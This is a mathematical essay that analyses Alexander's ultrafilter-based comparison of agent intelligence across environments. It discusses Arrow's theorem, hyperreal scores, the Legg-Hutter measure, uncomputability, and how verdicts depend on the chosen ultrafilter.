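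In the class of all environments, however, any two different agents each outperform the other somewhere, so the environments never unanimously rank one agent above another. Their votes are also linked, because reversing the sign of every reward in an environment gives another environment that always votes the opposite way. The environments used to prove that any two agents each outperform the other give every agent one of two total rewards, so none of these environments can rank three agents without a tie.

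If all environments vote, their votes determine every margin. Suppose every environment votes the same way between agents $P$ and $Q$ as between agents $P'$ and $Q'$, respectively. For any environment $e$ and turn $t$, let $p$, $q$, $p'$ and $q'$ be the lists of the four agents' first $t$ actions in $e$.

For any list of $t$ actions, there is another environment that behaves exactly like $e$ until the agent has taken its $t$th action. It then gives one reward, possibly negative, that brings the agent's total reward to 1 if its actions match the list and to 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0. Each agent takes the same first $t$ actions in this environment as in $e$.

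- Suppose $p$ and $q$ are different. If the list is $p$, then $P$ beats $Q$, so $P'$ must beat $Q'$. Only an agent whose actions match $p$ gets a point, so $p' = p$. If the list is $q$, the same reasoning gives $q' = q$.
- Suppose $p$ and $q$ are the same. Then $P$ and $Q$ tie whatever the list is, so $P'$ and $Q'$ must tie too. This is possible for every list only if $p' = q'$.

If $P$ and $Q$ ever act differently in $e$, their lists differ from that turn on. Then $P'$ acts exactly as $P$ does in $e$, and $Q'$ exactly as $Q$ does, so the two margins are equal. If $P$ and $Q$ never act differently in $e$, neither do $P'$ and $Q'$, and both margins are 0.

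A weighted sum can therefore meet the conditions that were supposed to lead to an ultrafilter. Let the numbered environments award $k/(k+1)$ points and have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let all other environments have weight 0. The resulting ranking of agents is complete and transitive. It depends only on the margins, and so only on the votes of all the environments. It cannot violate unanimity, because the environments never unanimously prefer one agent to another.

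No ultrafilter gives the weighted sum's ranking. Let $R$ be the agent that always plays 0. Let $P$ do the same except that it starts with 1 if its first observation is 0, and let $Q$ do the same except that it starts with 1 if its first observation is 1. The weighted sum ranks both $P$ and $Q$ above $R$. But $P$ can beat $R$ only in environments whose first observation is 0, and $Q$ only in those whose first observation is 1. These sets are disjoint, so they cannot both be winning blocs.

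The restrictions that Alexander mentions are therefore easy to exploit if every environment votes. The proof also works if the only voters are the computable environments with rational rewards, which can be listed, as his definition requires. So Arrow's conditions force an ultrafilter on the numbered environments, where the votes are free, but not on the much larger class that a definition of general intelligence is supposed to cover. One can still require winning blocs in the larger class, but only as a further assumption.

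### Three verdicts on one pair

The candidates in Alexander's 2019 paper are not the agents themselves. He holds a separate election for each pair of agents, A and B, with three possible verdicts as the candidates. Each environment ranks the verdicts according to how the two agents score in it:

| Scores in the environment | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores more | A is more intelligent | they are equal | B is more intelligent |
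| B scores more | B is more intelligent | they are equal | A is more intelligent |
| A and B tie | they are equal | A is more intelligent | B is more intelligent |

Alexander notes that the order of the last two choices after a tie is arbitrary.

In this election, Arrow's transitivity condition applies to the three verdicts and does not constrain rankings across different pairs of agents. Using different ultrafilters for different pairs could therefore meet his conditions in every election and still rank agents in a cycle. Suppose the scores of agents X, Y and Z depend on the remainder when the environment's number is divided by 3. X outscores Y and Y outscores Z when the remainder is 0, and Z outscores X when it is 1. A free ultrafilter that contains the environments with remainder 0 ranks X above Y and Y above Z. If we compare Z and X with a free ultrafilter that contains the environments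 with remainder 1, Z ranks above X, which completes the cycle.

Arrow's theorem also does not apply to the verdicts when there are finitely many environments, because no environment ranks "they are equal" last. If we place this verdict between the other two on a line, every ranking is single-peaked, so by Black's theorem an odd number of environments can decide by majority vote. For example, if A wins in one environment, B wins in another and they tie in a third, "they are equal" beats each of the other verdicts by two votes to one. The difficulty appears only when we require the results for different pairs of agents to be consistent with each other. Arrow's theorem therefore does not rule out an easy, non-dictatorial solution for a single pair, although Alexander writes that it would crush all hope of such a solution with finitely many environments.

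Kirman and Sondermann's theorem motivates Alexander's definition but does not require it. Alexander presents the election as a heuristic for finding the definition, and accepts that one can debate whether the theorem's conditions are appropriate. The definition uses the same ultrafilter to compare every pair of agents, and he proves directly from the ultrafilter conditions that the comparison is transitive.

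## The ultrafilter comparator and its verdicts

To compare agents, Alexander first fixes an infinite list of environments $e_0, e_1, e_2, \ldots$ and an ultrafilter on the natural numbers, which specifies which sets of positions in the list are winning blocs. He calls the list and the ultrafilter together an electorate. For any two agents $P$ and $Q$, let

$$W = \{n : P \text{ outperforms } Q \text{ in } e_n\},$$

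$$L = \{n : Q \text{ outperforms } P \text{ in } e_n\},$$

$$T = \{n : P \text{ and } Q \text{ earn the same total in } e_n\}.$$

According to the electorate, $P$ is more intelligent than $Q$ if $W$ is a winning bloc, less intelligent if $L$ is, and equally intelligent if $T$ is.

### The two basic proofs

Exactly one of these verdicts holds for any two agents, because the sets $W$, $L$ and $T$ divide the list into three parts, and exactly one part of any finite division is a winning bloc.

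The verdicts are also transitive. If $P$ ranks above $Q$ and $Q$ ranks above $R$, then $P$ outperforms $Q$ throughout one winning bloc, and $Q$ outperforms $R$ throughout a possibly different one. The intersection of these blocs is also a winning bloc, and $P$ outperforms $R$ throughout it, so $P$ ranks above $R$.

The same argument works if one or both comparisons are ties. If $P$ ranks above $Q$ and $Q$ ties with $R$, then $P$ ranks above $R$, and if both comparisons are ties, then $P$ ties with $R$. The comparator therefore sorts all agents into grades. Agents in the same grade tie, and of any two grades, one is higher. The verdict on two agents depends only on their own results, so, unlike on HELM, adding a new agent never changes how the others rank against each other.

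Alexander and Pedersen later defined one relation instead of three: $P$ is no better than $Q$ if the environments in which $P$ does no better than $Q$ form a winning bloc. This gives the same verdicts as Alexander's definition when every total is finite. But their main examples also allow environments where an agent has no definite total, and two agents count as tied in an environment if either has no total there.

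This convention breaks their proof of transitivity, which assumes that comparisons within each environment are transitive. Suppose an environment gives 2 points if the first action is 2, 1 point if it is 1, and −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on forever if it is 0. An agent that plays 0 has no defined total, so it ties with both an agent that plays 2 and an agent that plays 1, even though the agent that plays 2 outscores the agent that plays 1. If a winning bloc consists of environments like this, the overall verdicts are not transitive either. Alexander's requirement that every total converge avoids the problem, and so would a convention that ranks an undefined total below every defined one.

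### Verdicts in the numbered environments

Suppose the list consists of the numbered environments and the ultrafilter is free. The agent that always plays 8 ranks above the agent that always plays 7 because it wins in every environment. The agent that repeats the number shown to it ranks above both because it beats them in all but finitely many environments.

The even agent A ranks above the odd agent B if the even numbers are a winning bloc, and below it if the odd numbers are. The definition does not determine which agent ranks higher, because that depends on the choice of free ultrafilter.

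The agents X, Y and Z formed a cycle under the frequency rule. Their scores depend on the remainder when the environment's number is divided by 3, and exactly one of the three remainder classes is a winning bloc. All environments in that class rank the agents in the same way, and this becomes the overall ranking:

| Remainder of the winning class | Overall ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 | X, Y, Z |
| 1 | Y, Z, X |
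| 2 | Z, X, Y |

In each pair of agents, one outscores the other in two thirds of the environments, but each possible ranking contradicts one of these majorities. If the winning class has remainder 0, for example, X ranks above Z, although Z outscores X in two thirds of the environments.

The same reasoning applies to any finite group of agents. Three agents can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so we can divide the environments into 13 sets, some perhaps empty, by how the three agents rank in them. Exactly one of these sets is a winning bloc, and its ranking is the overall ranking. Every winning bloc of a free ultrafilter is infinite, so the comparator's ranking of any finite group matches the group's ranking in infinitely many individual environments.

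The ultrafilter comparator never produces a compromise. Suppose one specialist scores 10 in every even environment and 0 in every odd one, another specialist does the reverse, and an all-rounder scores 9 everywhere. The all-rounder comes second in every environment, so it comes second overall, whichever ultrafilter we use. A weighted sum with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … ranks the all-rounder first, with 9 points to the specialists' 20/3 and 10/3.

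This result is awkward for a measure of general ability, because the all-rounder is the only one of the three agents that does well in every environment. Someone who agrees with Alexander that margins reflect only the scale of the rewards can reply that the all-rounder's scores of 9 are not evidence that it nearly matched the specialists. If only the order of the scores matters, we know only that in each environment, one of the specialists beats the all-rounder.

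### How many grades there are

If every total is one of $k$ values, the comparator sorts the agents into at most $k$ grades. To prove this, we divide the environments into $k$ parts according to the total a given agent earns. Exactly one part is a winning bloc, and we call the total earned there the agent's winning value. For any two agents, the environments in which both earn their winning values are the intersection of two winning blocs, so they also form a winning bloc. If the two values are the same, the agents tie in all these environments and rank equally. Otherwise, the agent with the larger winning value ranks higher.

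In the numbered environments, every such agent also ties with the constant-score agent that always plays its winning value. If the even numbers are a winning bloc, A is equal to the agent that always plays 1, even though that agent also earns a point in every odd environment. If the odd numbers are a winning bloc instead, A is equal to the agent that always plays 0. Pass-or-fail tests therefore can't separate agents into more than two grades, even if there are infinitely many tests.

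Alexander's chess example has the same problem. An environment in his list gives a reward of +1 for the move that wins the game, −1 for the move that loses it, and 0 for every other move. The total reward is always 1, 0 or −1, so there are at most three grades of chess player. An agent that wins only in every millionth environment could be in the highest grade, along with agents that win nearly every game. Alexander defends his disregard for margins by pointing out that Elo ratings also depend only on wins, losses and draws. But Elo ratings can distinguish many levels of skill, because they reflect how often a player wins.

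A different list of environments would give finer grades. Let environment $n$ consist of one game against each of the first $n$ programs, with a point for each win, so the total can be any whole number from 0 to $n$. If one player's share of wins approaches 60% as $n$ grows and another's approaches 50%, the first scores higher in all but finitely many environments and so ranks higher. With this list, the comparator extends the frequency rule, so it also depends on the order in which we list the chess programs.

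When scores are unlimited, as in the numbered environments, there are at least as many grades as positive real numbers. For each positive real number $x$, let an agent respond to the number $n$ by playing $xn$ rounded down to a whole number. If $y$ is larger than $x$, then $yn$ exceeds $xn$ by at least 1 once $n$ is large enough, so the agent for $y$ wins in all but finitely many environments and the two agents have different grades.

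### Improvements that make no difference

Agent C scores 2 in every even environment, twice what A scores there, and 0 in every odd one. If the even numbers are a winning bloc, C ranks above A, and A ranks above B. If the odd numbers are a winning bloc, B ranks first and C ties with A, because both score 0 in every odd environment. Raising C's score in the even environments from 2 to a million would not change either ranking.

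The comparator respects unanimity, since an agent that wins in every environment ranks higher. It also never ranks an agent below one that it dominates. But it may rank the two as equal, even when one does better in infinitely many environments and worse in none. Such ties occur under every free ultrafilter, because either the even or the odd numbers are not a winning bloc, and an improvement confined to that set doesn't change the ranking.

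The proof about renumbering showed that an ordinal comparator can respect dominance only if it depends on the labels. The ultrafilter comparator depends on the labels but still does not fully respect dominance.

No finite number of ultrafilters solves this, even if we use a second to break ties, a third to break the remaining ties, and so on. If there are $m$ ultrafilters, we can divide the environments into $m + 1$ infinite sets. Each ultrafilter makes exactly one of these sets a winning bloc, so at least one set is not a winning bloc under any of them. If an agent improves only on that set, it stays tied with its earlier version at every stage.

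A simpler tie-breaker is to prefer the agent with the higher score in the lowest-numbered environment where the tied agents' scores differ. The resulting rule is still ordinal and transitive, and it always ranks an agent above any agent that the first one dominates. But many comparisons then depend on a single environment. Suppose the odd numbers are a winning bloc, and an agent scores 0 in environment 0 and in every odd environment, and a million in every other even one. This agent ties with A under the ultrafilter, and the tie-breaker ranks A higher because A scores 1 in environment 0.

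### One number for each agent

Alexander's comparator is equivalent to one that assigns each agent a hyperreal number, although he set out to compare agents without assigning them numbers. The hyperreal numbers extend the real numbers to include infinite numbers and infinitesimals. A positive infinitesimal is larger than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

We can construct hyperreal numbers from infinite lists of real numbers and a free ultrafilter. Two lists represent the same hyperreal number if they agree on a winning bloc. One number is smaller than another if its list has smaller entries on a winning bloc. To add or multiply two numbers, we add or multiply their lists entry by entry. A real number $r$ corresponds to the constant list $r, r, r, \ldots$. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that each free ultrafilter defines, in some sense, a different version of the hyperreals.

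An agent's score list therefore represents a hyperreal number, and Alexander's comparator ranks agents by the size of these numbers.

Hyperreal numbers obey the ordinary rules of algebra, which gives a quick way to derive some of the earlier verdicts. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the numbers of agents A, B and C. Adding and multiplying their score lists gives

$$a + b = 1, \qquad ab = 0, \qquad c = 2a.$$

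A product is 0 only if one of its factors is, so either $a$ or $b$ is 0, and the other is 1. If $a$ is 0, then $c$ is also 0, and C ties with A.

Hyperreal numbers can also distinguish agents whose scores have the same limit along the ultrafilter. Suppose action $k$ earns $k/(k+1)$ points. An agent that repeats the number shown to it scores 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, and an agent that doubles the number scores 0, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7, …. Both lists converge to 1, so ranking by limits would make the agents equal. Their hyperreal numbers are both infinitely close to 1, but the doubling agent's is larger, so the comparator ranks that agent higher.

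An agent's number does not measure how much intelligence it has. If we multiply all rewards in environment $n$ by $n + 1$, the number for the agent that always plays 1 changes from 1 to an infinite number, but the ranking of the agents stays the same.

### Why real numbers are not enough

*A game-theoretic derivation of the $\sqrt{dt}$ effect* (2018) notes that, among lists of whole numbers that increase without bound, faster growth gives a larger infinite number. For instance, an agent that scores $n^2$ in environment $n$ has a larger number than one that scores $1000n$. So the comparator ranks agents whose scores grow without limit by how quickly those scores grow along the list.

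Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, used the same construction to compare predictors, which are agents that play a game against evaders. In each round, the predictor and the evader simultaneously choose 0 or 1, and the predictor tries to match the evader's choice. The predictor learns the evader if it always succeeds from some round onwards. In 2011, Hibbard had proposed measuring predictors by the evaders they can learn, with evaders grouped into levels by how quickly their running times grow. Alexander and Hibbard pointed out that any method of comparing growth rates could replace these levels. In one of their methods, a function $f$ outgrows a function $g$ if the numbers $n$ for which $f(n) > g(n)$ form a winning bloc.

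With this method, Alexander and Hibbard say only that a predictor's intelligence is at least a given hyperreal number. They do not assign each predictor a single hyperreal number because a predictor may learn every evader below many different growth rates, and a bounded collection of hyperreal numbers has no natural choice of upper bound. To get a single number, they use a larger system, the surreal numbers. This difficulty does not arise in the numbered environments, because each agent has only one score list.

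Alexander and Hibbard also proved that real numbers cannot measure growth rates. They assumed that the measure takes arbitrarily large values, and that it gives $f$ a larger value than $g$ whenever $f(n) > g(n)$ for all but finitely many $n$. The first assumption is unnecessary, and without it the result applies directly to agents.

Suppose we could give each agent in the numbered environments a real number, so that an agent always has a larger number than any agent it outperforms in all but finitely many environments. Let $s$ be the smallest real number that no agent's number exceeds, or infinity if there is no such limit. Choose agents with score lists $f_0, f_1, f_2, \ldots$ whose numbers approach $s$, and let $G$ be an agent with the score list

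$$g(n) = 1 + f_0(n) + f_1(n) + \cdots + f_n(n).$$

From environment $m$ onwards, the sum includes $f_m(n)$, so $G$ outperforms the agent with score list $f_m$ in all but finitely many environments. This is true for every $m$, so $G$'s number is larger than every chosen agent's, and is therefore at least $s$. That is impossible if $s$ is infinite. If $s$ is finite, an agent that scores one point more than $G$ in every environment must have a number larger than $s$, which is also impossible.

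Therefore, no real-valued measure can reproduce a free-ultrafilter ranking of all agents in the numbered environments. No such measure can even agree with the cofinite rule, so for any weighted sum, some agent beats another in all but finitely many environments without getting a higher score. Bounding the rewards doesn't help, since giving $k/(k+1)$ points instead of $k$ leaves every win and loss unchanged. Real numbers are sufficient only if we restrict the agents or their scores, for example by limiting scores to a fixed finite number of values.

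### Agents that all measure zero

Hyperreal numbers can also refine the Legg-Hutter measure. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (2024), describe a "Garden of Eden" environment with one forbidden action. The agent receives 1 point at the start and loses it the first time it takes the forbidden action. All other rewards are 0.

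Suppose an agent takes the forbidden action with probability $q$ on every turn. After $n$ actions, the probability that it has never taken the forbidden one is $(1-q)^n$, which is also its expected total. After ten actions, this is about 0.90 for an agent with $q = 1\%$ and $10^{-20}$ for one with $q = 99\%$. But as $n$ grows, both values approach 0, so both agents have an expected total of 0 in the endless environment.

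Other environments could still give the two agents different scores on the Legg-Hutter measure. Alexander and Pedersen prevent this by constructing a special reference machine. The Garden of Eden has complexity 1, its mirror image (with the sign of every reward reversed) has complexity 2, and every other environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. The two agents ignore their rewards, so they behave in the same way in an environment and its mirror image, and their expected totals there add up to 0. Only the Garden of Eden and its own mirror image have unequal weights, so each agent's score is

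$$\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) V = \tfrac14 V,$$

where $V$ is its expected total in the Garden of Eden. Since $V$ is 0, both agents measure 0, as does every agent of this kind with $q$ above 0.

The proposed remedy calculates the weighted sum of expected totals after each turn, instead of using only the final totals. The results form an infinite list, which a free ultrafilter turns into a hyperreal number. For the two agents, the entries are $0.99^n/4$ and $0.01^n/4$. Both hyperreals are positive infinitesimals, but the first is larger, so the agent that rarely takes the forbidden action ranks higher. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the hyperreal measure always differs from the ordinary one by at most an infinitesimal. It can therefore separate agents that were tied, but it cannot reverse an existing ranking. They need the extra restriction that every agent's expected running total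 in each environment stays between −1 and 1.

This construction applies the ultrafilter to turns rather than environments. Alexander's comparator could produce the same verdict if we extended it to expected totals and gave it a list of shorter gardens, with the $n$th garden ending after $n$ actions. Neither version needs a free ultrafilter for this example. The 1% agent is ahead from the first action onwards, so the cofinite rule would be enough. The choice of ultrafilter matters only when two agents keep overtaking each other forever. The hyperreal measure still depends on the reference machine.

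One might object that the two agents really are equal, since each will eventually take the forbidden action with probability 1. Alexander and Pedersen answer that nobody runs an agent for ever, and that the 1% agent is clearly better over any finite number of turns. They also compare the random outcomes in which each agent avoids the forbidden action for ever. If both agents use the same random numbers, the 1% agent succeeds whenever the 99% agent does, and in other cases too, although both sets of outcomes have probability 0. (The paper prints this inclusion the wrong way round.)

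Another objection is that the reference machine is contrived. Alexander and Pedersen conjecture that similar ties exist for more familiar machines, but have no example. They accept that discounting future rewards would also separate the two agents, though Legg and Hutter had reasons for avoiding a discount factor. For anyone who does not share those reasons, discounting seems simpler because it needs neither hyperreal numbers nor an ultrafilter.

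### No algorithm can give every verdict

We cannot determine how a free ultrafilter ranks two agents by running them in finitely many environments, since their scores in the remaining environments could be anything. There is also no algorithm that takes the programs of any two agents and always returns the correct verdict, whichever free ultrafilter we use.

Suppose there were such an algorithm for the numbered environments. Let $O$ be a program that always plays 1. Let $D$ be a program that works as follows when it sees the number $n$:

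1. It runs the algorithm for $n$ steps on the programs of $D$ and $O$.
2. If the algorithm has declared $D$ more intelligent than $O$ within those $n$ steps, $D$ plays 0.
3. Otherwise, $D$ plays 2.

$D$ has to use its own program as an input. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, makes this possible by showing how to write programs that can reproduce their own text. $D$ always chooses an action after finitely many steps, so it is a proper agent.

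If the algorithm declares $D$ more intelligent after $t$ steps, $D$ scores 0 and $O$ scores 1 in environment $t$ and every later environment. $O$ therefore wins in all but finitely many environments and ranks above $D$ under every free ultrafilter, so the algorithm is wrong. If the algorithm gives any other verdict, or never gives one, $D$ scores 2 in every environment and ranks above $O$, so the algorithm has failed to give the correct verdict.

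The proof uses only cofinite sets of wins, so it applies equally to the cofinite rule, and the difficulty does not arise because nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter. Even an algorithm that never makes a mistake, but sometimes gives no answer, must fail to declare $D$ more intelligent than $O$, although $D$ beats $O$ in every environment. With a principal ultrafilter, by contrast, an algorithm only needs to run both agents in one numbered environment and compare their first actions.

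Alexander and Hibbard use a related argument to show that no algorithm can compare predictors on Hibbard's original measure. They start with a weak predictor that always predicts 1 and a strong predictor with a higher measure. For any computer program $M$, they build another predictor that predicts 1 until $M$ halts, then copies the strong predictor. The new predictor ranks above the weak one exactly when $M$ halts. An algorithm for comparing predictors could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Alexander and Hibbard conjecture that their hyperreal version is even harder to compute.

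The Legg-Hutter measure is not computable either, as Alexander and Pedersen point out in defence of their hyperreal measure, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. But a weighted sum with simpler weights is easier to use than a free ultrafilter. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and an agent's total reward in each environment is between 0 and 1. An algorithm can run two agents in one numbered environment after another until one agent's lead in weighted score is larger than the total weight of the remaining environments. If the agents' final scores differ, this eventually happens, and the leading agent ranks higher. If the scores are equal, the algorithm may run for ever.

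## How far the verdict depends on the ultrafilter chosen

Nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter, but many exist, and they give different verdicts. We can see how much a verdict depends on the choice by asking when all free ultrafilters give the same verdict.

### When all free ultrafilters agree

Suppose the environments in the list are all different, and let $P$ and $Q$ be two agents. Every free ultrafilter ranks $P$ above $Q$ if and only if $P$ outperforms $Q$ in all but finitely many environments.

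If $P$ outperforms $Q$ in all but finitely many environments, then $P$ ranks above $Q$ under every free ultrafilter, because every cofinite set is a winning bloc. Conversely, suppose that the set $S$ of environments where $P$ does not outperform $Q$ is infinite. Every cofinite set leaves out only finitely many members of $S$, so it overlaps $S$. We can therefore add $S$ to the cofinite sets and extend the collection to a free ultrafilter, as in the proof that free ultrafilters exist. Under this ultrafilter $S$ is a winning bloc, so its complement, the set of environments where $P$ outperforms $Q$, is not, and $P$ does not rank above $Q$.

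The argument uses only that $S$ is infinite, so any infinite set of environments is a winning bloc under some free ultrafilter. If $P$ and $Q$ each win infinitely often, one free ultrafilter ranks $P$ higher and another ranks $Q$ higher. If they also tie infinitely often, a third ranks them equal.

Over the class of all environments, any two different agents each outperform the other in infinitely many environments. So one free ultrafilter on this class ranks an excellent chess program above the agent that always plays 0, and another ranks it below. Infinitely many environments also never give any reward, and a free ultrafilter that contains the set of these environments ranks all agents as equal. If all we know about a comparator is that it uses a free ultrafilter on this class, we can't infer that any agent is more capable than any other.

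This freedom over pairs does not extend to larger groups. Some free ultrafilter gives a particular ranking of three agents if and only if infinitely many environments rank them that way. For example, each pair of the agents X, Y and Z can be ranked either way, but only three of the six possible orders of all three agents are available, because no environment ranks them in the other orders.

The class of all environments has similar gaps. Suppose one agent always plays 0, a second does the same except that it starts with 1 if its first observation is 0, and a third does the same except that it starts with 1 if its first observation is 1. For any two of these agents, the choice of ultrafilter can put either one ahead. But in every environment at least two of the three behave identically, so every ultrafilter ranks at least two of them as equal.

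### Finite evidence

Changing two agents' scores in finitely many environments does not change the verdict a free ultrafilter gives. Some winning bloc of environments supported the original verdict. Removing the affected environments from this bloc leaves another winning bloc, where the scores are unchanged.

Test results therefore cannot settle a free verdict by themselves, though they can be evidence about it. If a program has won in a million environments, we may reasonably expect it to keep winning, especially if we have read its code and know why it wins. But this expectation assumes that later environments resemble the earlier ones, and the ultrafilter does not support that assumption. The cofinite and frequency rules have the same weakness.

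Weighted sums do not. Let one agent score 1000 in each of the first ten numbered environments and 0 in all the others, and let a second agent score 0 in the first ten and 1 in all the others. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, their scores are

$$1000\left(\tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1{1024}\right) = 1000 \cdot \tfrac{1023}{1024} \approx 999, \qquad \tfrac1{2048} + \tfrac1{4096} + \cdots = \tfrac1{1024} \approx 0.001.$$

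The first agent's weighted score is about a million times the second's, but the second agent ranks higher under every free ultrafilter. Other weights could reverse the weighted ranking, for example by giving the first ten environments only a millionth of the total weight. But as long as those ten have any weight, replacing 1000 with a large enough number puts the first agent ahead again, whereas no number is large enough to do this under a free ultrafilter.

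Which result is better depends partly on whether environments that nobody will ever run should matter. Alexander thinks they should, and gives the example of a world chess champion trapped on the sinking Titanic. The champion will almost certainly never play another game, but their chess skill still seems relevant to their intelligence. This is a fair reason to count environments that will never exist, though Alexander grants that one could answer the other way. But it doesn't justify ignoring the environments that do exist, and a free ultrafilter gives those no weight if people only ever run finitely many.

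### Rule by one environment

Alexander wants a free ultrafilter because a principal one would make every comparison depend on a single environment. Alexander and Pedersen say that with free ultrafilters we can be sure the comparisons are "not necessarily trivial". They need the cautious wording because some free ultrafilters give exactly the same verdicts as a principal one.

A free ultrafilter can rank agents by their scores in a single environment. Let $e$ be an environment that pays nothing after turn $m$, whatever the agent does. For example, $e$ could be one game of chess against one program, with a move limit. For each natural number $n$, let $e_n$ match $e$ up to turn $m$, then show the number $n$ on every later turn and pay nothing. These environments are all different, but every agent earns the same total in each of them as in $e$. There are infinitely many of them, so some free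 ultrafilter makes them a winning bloc, and it ranks one agent above another exactly when the first scores more in $e$.

No single copy is a dictator, since we could remove any one of them without changing a verdict. But all the copies vote the same way, so every agent is again equal to some agent that ignores everything it receives. Alexander's definition doesn't require the environments in the list to be different, so one could also list $e$ itself infinitely many times.

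Forbidding two environments that give every agent the same total does not prevent this either. Suppose all the totals in $e$ are whole numbers. After turn $m$, we can start a different game in each copy, with its scores scaled to lie between 0 and ½. The copies are now different tasks, but the later games can only break ties, because an agent that leads in $e$ leads by at least one point and so still wins in every copy.

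For some lists of environments, the choice of ultrafilter does not affect how an agent that reads its input compares with one that ignores it. Let environment $n$ show the number $n$ and give 1 point if the agent's first action is $n$, and 0 otherwise. An agent that reads the number and repeats it scores 1 in every environment. An agent that ignores its input always starts with the same action $k$, so it scores 1 in environment $k$ and 0 in the others. The reading agent therefore wins in all but one environment, and every free ultrafilter ranks it higher.

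The reading agent also ranks above any agent that follows a finite table of correct answers and plays 0 when the table runs out, because such an agent scores in only finitely many environments. But an agent that reads only even numbers and plays 0 on odd ones ties with the reading agent if the even numbers are a winning bloc, and with the agents that ignore their input if the odd numbers are.

### Different kinds of intelligence

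An electorate is a list of environments with an ultrafilter. Alexander accepts that we generally can't use the verdict under one electorate to infer anything about the verdict under another. He considers this an advantage, because not all instances of intelligence are comparable in ordinary life, and different electorates might measure different types of intelligence.

This is plausible when a winning bloc corresponds to a recognisable ability. If infinitely many environments in the list reward translating documents, we can choose a free ultrafilter that makes them a winning bloc, and the comparator's verdict will then depend only on those environments. Listing only those environments would have the same effect. But many blocs correspond to no such ability. An ultrafilter that favours the even-numbered environments over the odd-numbered ones puts agent A above agent B, but it is hard to see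 what kind of intelligence A has more of.

Prioritizing an ability also leaves most of the choice of ultrafilter open. If we make the translation environments a winning bloc, and two agents each win in infinitely many of them, their ranking still depends on the ultrafilter. We could narrow the priority to legal translation, then to legal translation from Finnish, and so on, but even an infinite list of such priorities would leave some pair of agents undecided.

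To prove this for the numbered environments, let $S_1, S_2, S_3, \ldots$ be the sets we want as winning blocs. Any finitely many of them must have infinitely many environments in common, or no free ultrafilter could include them all. We can therefore choose an environment $p_1$ from $S_1$, a new environment $p_2$ that belongs to both $S_1$ and $S_2$, a new $p_3$ that belongs to the first three sets, and so on. Each $S_k$ contains every chosen environment from $p_k$ onwards.

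Suppose one agent wins in $p_1, p_3, p_5, \ldots$ and a second agent wins in all the other environments. Any finitely many of our priorities have infinitely many of the environments $p_1, p_3, p_5, \ldots$ in common, so we can add this set as a winning bloc and extend the collection to a free ultrafilter that satisfies every priority on the list and ranks the first agent higher. Adding $p_2, p_4, p_6, \ldots$ instead gives a free ultrafilter that also satisfies every priority but ranks the second agent higher.

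No choice of ultrafilter can favour the kind of ability shown by the all-rounder in the previous section. That agent scored 9 in every environment, while each of two specialists scored either 10 or 0, and it came second under every ultrafilter. To favour it, we would have to change the list of environments. If each environment contained one even-numbered task and one odd-numbered task, and the agents played each task as they would play it on its own, the all-rounder would score 18 every time and each specialist would score 10.

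### One parameter for many choices

Alexander also replies that comparing agents involves many choices, which the ultrafilter conveniently gathers into one. He calls the ultrafilter a "catch-all parameter" and gives risk aversion and discounting as examples of such choices.

Risk matters because environments can give negative rewards. Suppose one agent stops playing once it has earned 1 point, and another keeps playing and may earn more or suffer large punishments. Alexander thinks that which of them counts as more intelligent should depend on how risk-averse we are, and that the ultrafilter can represent this attitude.

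It does so poorly. Economists usually represent risk aversion by replacing each payoff with its utility, on a scale where further gains count for less and less. The larger of two payoffs still has the larger utility, so this never changes who wins in an environment, and the comparator's verdicts stay the same. The choice of winning blocs would have to represent the whole attitude. But consider environments in which the agent's first action is either to stop or to take one of two gambles:

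| Last digit of the environment's number | Stop | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −999 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −999 |
| 2 to 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A cautious person would prefer an agent that always stops to one that always takes the first gamble and to one that always takes the second. So would anyone who averaged the scores along the list, since each gambler averages −98.1. No ultrafilter ranks the stopping agent above both gamblers. It beats the first gambler only where the last digit is 0, and the second only where it is 1. These two sets don't overlap, so they can't both be winning blocs.

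With a different list of environments, every free ultrafilter would rank the stopping agent above each gambler. Let environment $n$ consist of the first $n$ of these tasks in a row. If the agents again play each task as they would play it alone, each gambler's total falls by nearly a thousand points for every ten tasks, so the stopping agent beats each gambler in all but finitely many environments.

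Alexander says that any scheme for making early rewards count more requires infinitely many arbitrary decisions, none with a known connection to intelligence. He suggests that one could instead choose an ultrafilter that favours environments whose rewards taper off exponentially. This works only if the list contains such environments. Suppose every environment in the list gives 1 point on turn 2 if the agent starts with action 1, or 2 points on turn 100 if it starts with action 2. With a discount factor of 0.95, the early point is worth about 0.90 and the two late points about 0.01 in total, so a discounted comparison favours action 1. But the comparator uses undiscounted totals, so it favours action 2 under every ultrafilter.

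Alexander's suggestion does better over the class of all environments. If an environment's rewards are bounded, the class contains a version of it that multiplies the reward on turn $i$ by $0.95^i$. There are infinitely many of these discounted versions, and some free ultrafilter makes them a winning bloc. This doesn't match ordinary discounting exactly, because the agents can see the smaller rewards and may act differently.

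Alexander compares the ultrafilter to a new constant in physics that replaces the product of several others. Physicists can measure such a constant, but no finite set of results can determine which free ultrafilter to use. There are also more free ultrafilters on the natural numbers than infinite lists of real numbers, so such lists could not identify them all. Still, he seems right that if a concept must depend on arbitrary choices, its definition should leave those choices open instead of fixing them silently. Leaving them open suits someone who wants to prove theorems about all the comparators at once, though anyone with two machines to compare still has to make the choices.

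### Verdicts that several ultrafilters share

Instead of choosing a single ultrafilter, we can choose a set of them and accept only the comparisons on which they all agree. We call $P$ at least as capable as $Q$ if no ultrafilter in the set ranks $Q$ above $P$, and more capable if at least one also ranks $P$ above $Q$. Both relations are transitive because each ultrafilter's ranking is.

The relation is complete only if the set of ultrafilters has a single member, at least in the numbered environments. If two ultrafilters differ, some set of environments is a winning bloc under one but not the other. An agent that wins in those environments and loses in all the others ranks above its opponent under the first ultrafilter and below it under the second.

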